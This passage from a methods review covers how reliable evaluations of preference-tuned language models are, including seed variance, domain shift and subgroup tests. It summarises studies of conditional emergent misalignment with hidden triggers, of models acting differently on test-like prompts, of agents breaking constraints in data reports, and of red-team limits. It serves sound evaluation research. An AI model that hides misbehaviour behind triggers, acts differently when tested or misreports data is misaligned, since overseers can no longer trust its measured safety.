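where $\sigma_{\mathrm{HO}}^2$ is the variance of the score from one split and $\tau$ is the covariance between scores from two splits. More splits shrink the first term, but the total never falls below $\tau$, because all the splits reuse the same data. A common approximation suggests that if each split tests on 20% of the data, going beyond five splits gains little. Eve and colleagues found that the gain continued well past that point. On real data, which included tissue images and language tasks, 20 splits reduced evaluation noise as much as a test set up to about 11 times larger would have done. That figure leaves out variation in how good the trained models really are.

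O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain why the type of split affects variance. Repeated random splits add noise because, by chance, they test some items more often than others. K-fold tests every item equally often, so to a first approximation it has the lowest possible variance, whatever the number of folds. The theory covers the choice of data and splits, with the training seed held fixed or averaged over.

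An SD across folds is also harder to interpret than a subset SD. When one trained model is tested on independent prompts, dividing the subset SD by $\sqrt{K}$ gives a valid standard error. In five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three-quarters of their training examples, so their scores aren't independent. O'Connell and Speiser cite an earlier proof that no estimator of the k-fold variance is unbiased for every data distribution.

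Preference-training studies usually have a separate test set, so they rarely need cross-validation folds. Researchers can retrain on different samples of the preference pairs and test every model on the same prompts. Unlike changing only the seed, this also shows how much the result depends on the choice of training pairs.

### When one run is enough

Authors usually defend single runs on grounds of cost, as many of their checklist answers show. The strength of this defence depends on the size of the model. In Li's study, a DPO run on one H100 graphics processor took 20 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and about six hours at 7 billion with LoRA. At Li's price of $3 an hour, five 7B runs of each of two methods would cost about $180. The defence is much stronger for the reinforcement-learning baseline of Yang and colleagues, where one run took 1,575 processor-hours.

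A large effect is a better defence. For two models trained once each and tested on the same 600 prompts, with 20% disagreement, the lead must be at least this large to be significant:

| Run-to-run SD | Standard error of the lead | Smallest significant lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2.3, as for DPO in Li's study | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 4.4, as for Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 6.5 | 12.7 |

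The 46-point gap that Deng and colleagues reported would exceed any of these thresholds, while A's 4-point lead exceeds only the lowest. An author with one run of each method has to take the run-to-run SD from another source, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos caution that applying their SD to other models or recipes means assuming that it holds for them.

If the lead is too small and more runs are too expensive, the author can limit the claim to the trained models: "On new prompts of this kind, our model trained with A beats our model trained with B by an estimated 4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 7.6; one training run each)." This helps anyone choosing which of the two models to deploy, because they will get exactly these weights. Someone who trains a new model with method A will get different weights, so their interval is −1.5 to 9.5 if the run-to-run SD is 1.5 points.

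## Whether results hold on other kinds of prompts

Random subsets of one test set can't show how a model will do on a kind of prompt that the test set leaves out. If all 600 of method A's test prompts are in English, its table entry would be 62.0 ± 3.0 even if A would lose every comparison in Greek.

Adding a few Greek prompts to the test set barely helps, because a random shuffle spreads them roughly evenly across the subsets. If A lost on all 30 Greek prompts in a set of 600, about ten would fall in each of the three subsets and lower each mean by about 3 points. With an overall win rate of 62%, the expected subset SD is 3.4 points whether A wins equally often in both languages or never wins in Greek.

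When the prompts in use differ from the prompts in a test, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. *TPO* (2026), which proposes a version of DPO for such conditions, uses the term more broadly, for changes at three levels: the mix of user groups, the prompts within a group, and the answers that people in a group prefer.

### A trigger that the standard test left out

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether mixing in harmless data prevents it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, with three or more seeds per mixture, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. They then repeated the test with an added instruction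 to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples.

| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python format, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python format, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

At a misbehavior rate of 0.4%, random subsets of 200 answers have an expected SD of less than half a percentage point. The same model misbehaves in more than a fifth of its answers when the format changes, even though an entry of 0.4 ± 0.4 would look like strong evidence of safety. Retraining with different seeds didn't expose the problem either, because rates on the standard test stayed low.

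The trigger can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing it with the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. With the Python format, the model then gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. The researchers could choose which cues to try because they knew what the bad examples looked like. A developer who doesn't know that bad examples got into the training data wouldn't know which cues to test.

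### Safety conclusions that depend on the benchmark

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. After training on GSM8K's mathematics problems, one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gave harmful answers much less often than before on the 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, but more often than before on the 500 prompts from BeaverTails-Intent.

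An author who used only SORRY-Bench would conclude that the mathematics training made the model safer, and results on random subsets of it would support the same conclusion. Pooling all 1,840 prompts before splitting them at random would hide the reversal between benchmarks. Chance may explain part of that reversal, because at the starting model's pooled rate of about 5%, one benchmark's score has a standard error of about 1 point.

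Safety classifiers can also mislabel new kinds of answers. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions began to answer unsafe prompts with single letters, and the classifier labelled many of these as unsafe, even though a single letter is harmless. The model's measured rate of harmful answers was 48.7%, compared with 27.0% before training.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents can rank the same models very differently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranks 12 models on four benchmarks and measures the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four random rankings would average. The benchmarks cover different risks, so they need not agree. But some used only 50 prompts per model, which allows a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. An error that large would reorder models with close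 scores even if the benchmarks measured the same thing.

Comparing only a few models adds another source of error. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent benchmarks had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

### Temperature, seeds and length of training

Real use can differ from a test in its settings as well as its prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how often 150 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) fulfilled SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each of two general instruction datasets. For each combination, they used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (passes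 through the data), which produced 100 checkpoints. The other 50 came from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after four epochs, depending on the seed. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate in every comparison but had no clear effect on Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped, so a study with one Llama run could have found the opposite. Under all these changes, fine-tuning on the original datasets still made both models fulfil more unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on Llama's own answers did much less damage to safety.

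The effect of longer training is less clear. Fraser and colleagues found that the rate of fulfilled requests rose or stayed level with more epochs. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who mainly counted answers that a classifier labeled harmful, found that harmfulness usually rose at first and then fell. The different measures may explain this. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while the rate of fulfilled requests rose.

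### Do rankings of preference-training methods change?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one domain and tested them on another. One experiment used preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles. The methods included PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. These are the win rates against human-written summaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

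| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

PPO went from last on Reddit posts to first on news, and DPO's 46-point lead over it disappeared. The top three methods on news are within 2 points of each other, so their order could easily be chance. PPO's rise is also less impressive than it looks, because it scored 15 points below SFT on Reddit posts, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its pattern of results partly to forgetting what it had learned about Reddit posts.

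The paper also concludes that DPO over-specialises, because its win rate fell by 32 points from Reddit posts to news. But the base model, which had no preference training, fell by 29 points, from 45.0% to 16.0%. DPO's win rate was 45 points higher than the base model's on Reddit posts and 42 points higher on news, so nearly all of its gain carried over. A drop between domains partly reflects how hard the new task is and how good the new reference answers are.

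Win rates changed little between engineering questions and cooking questions, but models trained only on the engineering questions scored 3 to 4 points lower when the judge was told to penalise engineering-style cooking advice. In a safety test with the OLMo-3-7B model, KTO beat DPO by 19 points on cybercrime prompts, the kind in the training data, and by 18 on prompts about violence. Each experiment tested transfer in only one direction.

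Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared the methods on three sets of harmful requests. The first came from the same source as the safety training data. The table shows how often each version of LLaMA-7B complied:

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (training source) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
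| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |

KTO was safer than PPO on prompts from the familiar source but much less safe on prompts from the two new sources. DPO beat KTO on all three sets, but the order reversed on all three when Qwen2 was the base model.

Janiak and colleagues also resampled the prompts, found narrow intervals, and concluded that random variation in prompt selection did not drive the results. Their conclusion holds for new prompts from the same sources, but the intervals can't be used to predict results on other kinds of prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF's 2,465 prompts, the 95% interval for KTO's rate is about 3.7% to 5.3%, while its rates on the other sets are 31% and 37%.

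### Testing whether a lead depends on the kind of prompt

When the difference between two methods varies with the kind of prompt, statisticians call this a method-by-group interaction. For two groups, an author can test it by subtracting one lead from the other. KTO's compliance rate was 1.6 points below PPO's on PKU-SafeRLHF and 13.2 points above it on BeaverTails, so the interaction is 14.8 points. The two sets contain different prompts, so the variances of the two differences add:

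$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{0.64^2 + 2.28^2} = 2.4$$

The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 19 points. The values 0.64 and 2.28 come from the unpaired formula, and a paired analysis would probably be more precise. The result applies only to these trained models.

It is not enough to find a significant lead in one group and a non-significant lead in another, because the two leads may not differ significantly from each other. Suppose A leads B by 8 points on coding questions, 4 on medical ones and 0 on everyday ones, with 200 prompts each. Each lead has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so only the coding lead is significant. A test of whether all three leads are equal adds up their squared distances from the average lead, divided by the squared standard error:

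$$\frac{(8-4)^2 + (4-4)^2 + (0-4)^2}{3.15^2} = 3.2$$

With 2 degrees of freedom, this gives $p = 0.20$, so the data are compatible with the same 4-point lead on every topic. But interactions are hard to detect. Detecting a difference in the lead between two equal halves of a test set takes about four times as many prompts as detecting an overall lead of the same size.

With many groups of unequal size, a mixed-effects model is more convenient. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search systems, models each score as the sum of a method effect, a group effect, their interaction, and random effects for the dataset and the individual query. An F test then checks whether the interaction is larger than noise alone would explain. The same model could be used to compare preference-training methods, with prompts in place of queries.

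### From tested topics to new ones

These tests compare the topics that the author chose. Extending the result to topics in general risks what the psychologist Herbert Clark, in 1973, called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies the idea to language models and recounts a thought experiment in which two researchers compare people's performance on nouns and verbs. Each picks a few words of both kinds. One finds that people score significantly higher on nouns, and the other finds the reverse. Both can be right about the words they picked, but neither has enough evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

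A's win rates of 70%, 62% and 54% on three topics have an SD of 8 points. If the topics were random draws from a wider range, and scores varied roughly normally across it, the 95% interval for one new topic would be

$$\bar s \pm t\,S\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}} = 62 \pm 4.30 \times 8 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{3}} = 62 \pm 40$$

This interval excludes almost no scores. With 20 topics and the same SD, it would be 62 ± 17. For A's average lead over B on new topics, the three leads of 8, 4 and 0 give an interval from −6 to 14 points, compared with 0.4 to 7.6 for new prompts on the same topics. Researchers also rarely draw topics at random. They usually pick ones that already have data, and no formula corrects for that.

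An author can make the same mistake with a mixed-effects model by letting only difficulty vary by topic. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that grade short answers, found that such models can lead to overly optimistic conclusions when a system is reliable on some items and unreliable on others. To draw conclusions about new topics, the author should also let the gap between methods vary by topic.

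### Scores for every group, including the worst

To find where a method fails, researchers can group the prompts by topic, source, language or difficulty and report each group's score. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends planning these groups when building the test set, because otherwise easy and common requests can crowd out the unusual ones that often cause failures.

An average over several kinds of prompts can be far from the result on any one of them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has two scenarios in which an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, for an average of about 36%.

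Group scores also let readers adjust for a different mix of prompts. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights each domain by its expected share of use. If 10% of a company's requests concern coding, 20% medicine and 70% everyday matters, A's expected win rate there is

$$0.1 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 62 + 0.7 \times 54 = 57.2\%$$

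This works only if the company's coding questions resemble the test's coding questions, and likewise for the other topics.

The worst group's score matters most when a failure in one group would be unacceptable. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains for it directly, with a loss that combines the average over groups with the worst group:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g \mathcal{L}_g + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g$$

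Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$ and $\mu_g$ is its weight. Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 shifts training from the average to the worst group, which can lower average performance. Such a method could therefore rank below plain DPO in a table with only average win rates, even if it improved performance on the worst group as intended.

When groups are small, chance makes the worst score look too low. If A's true win rate were 62% in each of ten groups of 60 prompts, the lowest observed score would average about 52%. Finding the worst group on one part of the data and scoring it on another corrects this, and the same approach works for picking the best method.

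### Reworded prompts and attacks

Testing on a domain left out of training, as Karouzos and colleagues did, changes many things at once, whereas rewording prompts isolates one of them. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote test-like prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, and a judge compared the answers to the two versions. Honesty rose by 12.6%, refusals rose by 12.8% and deception fell by 25.5%, so the models looked worse on the original prompts than on the realistic ones. Because each reworded prompt is paired with its original, the paired tests for comparing two methods can be used here too.

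People design adversarial prompts to make a model fail, which helps to find weaknesses. The failure rate on these prompts depends on how hard the attacker tried, so it doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared prompts from two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but the study couldn't check this for lack of public data.

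### When random subsets are enough

If the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that a model will receive in use, a result only needs to hold on new prompts of the same kind. Random subsets can then be used to estimate how much the result would vary, although the standard error computed from the item scores gives a more precise estimate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) comes close to this situation. It forecasts how often new models will misbehave after release, using about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. The data exclude business accounts, temporary chats and traffic from programmers' tools, so the estimates apply best to the remaining traffic.

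Model rankings can also stay much the same on new data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites studies of image classifiers and of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in which the order of models on new or hidden test data closely matched the original order. The new data in both cases were meant to resemble the old, so these studies support using random subsets to judge whether rankings will hold on similar data, but not whether they will hold in a different domain.

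Even a perfectly representative sample of real traffic contains few rare requests. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of use would appear, on average, less than once among 600 prompts. If a failure on such prompts would be serious, the author needs a separate test for them.
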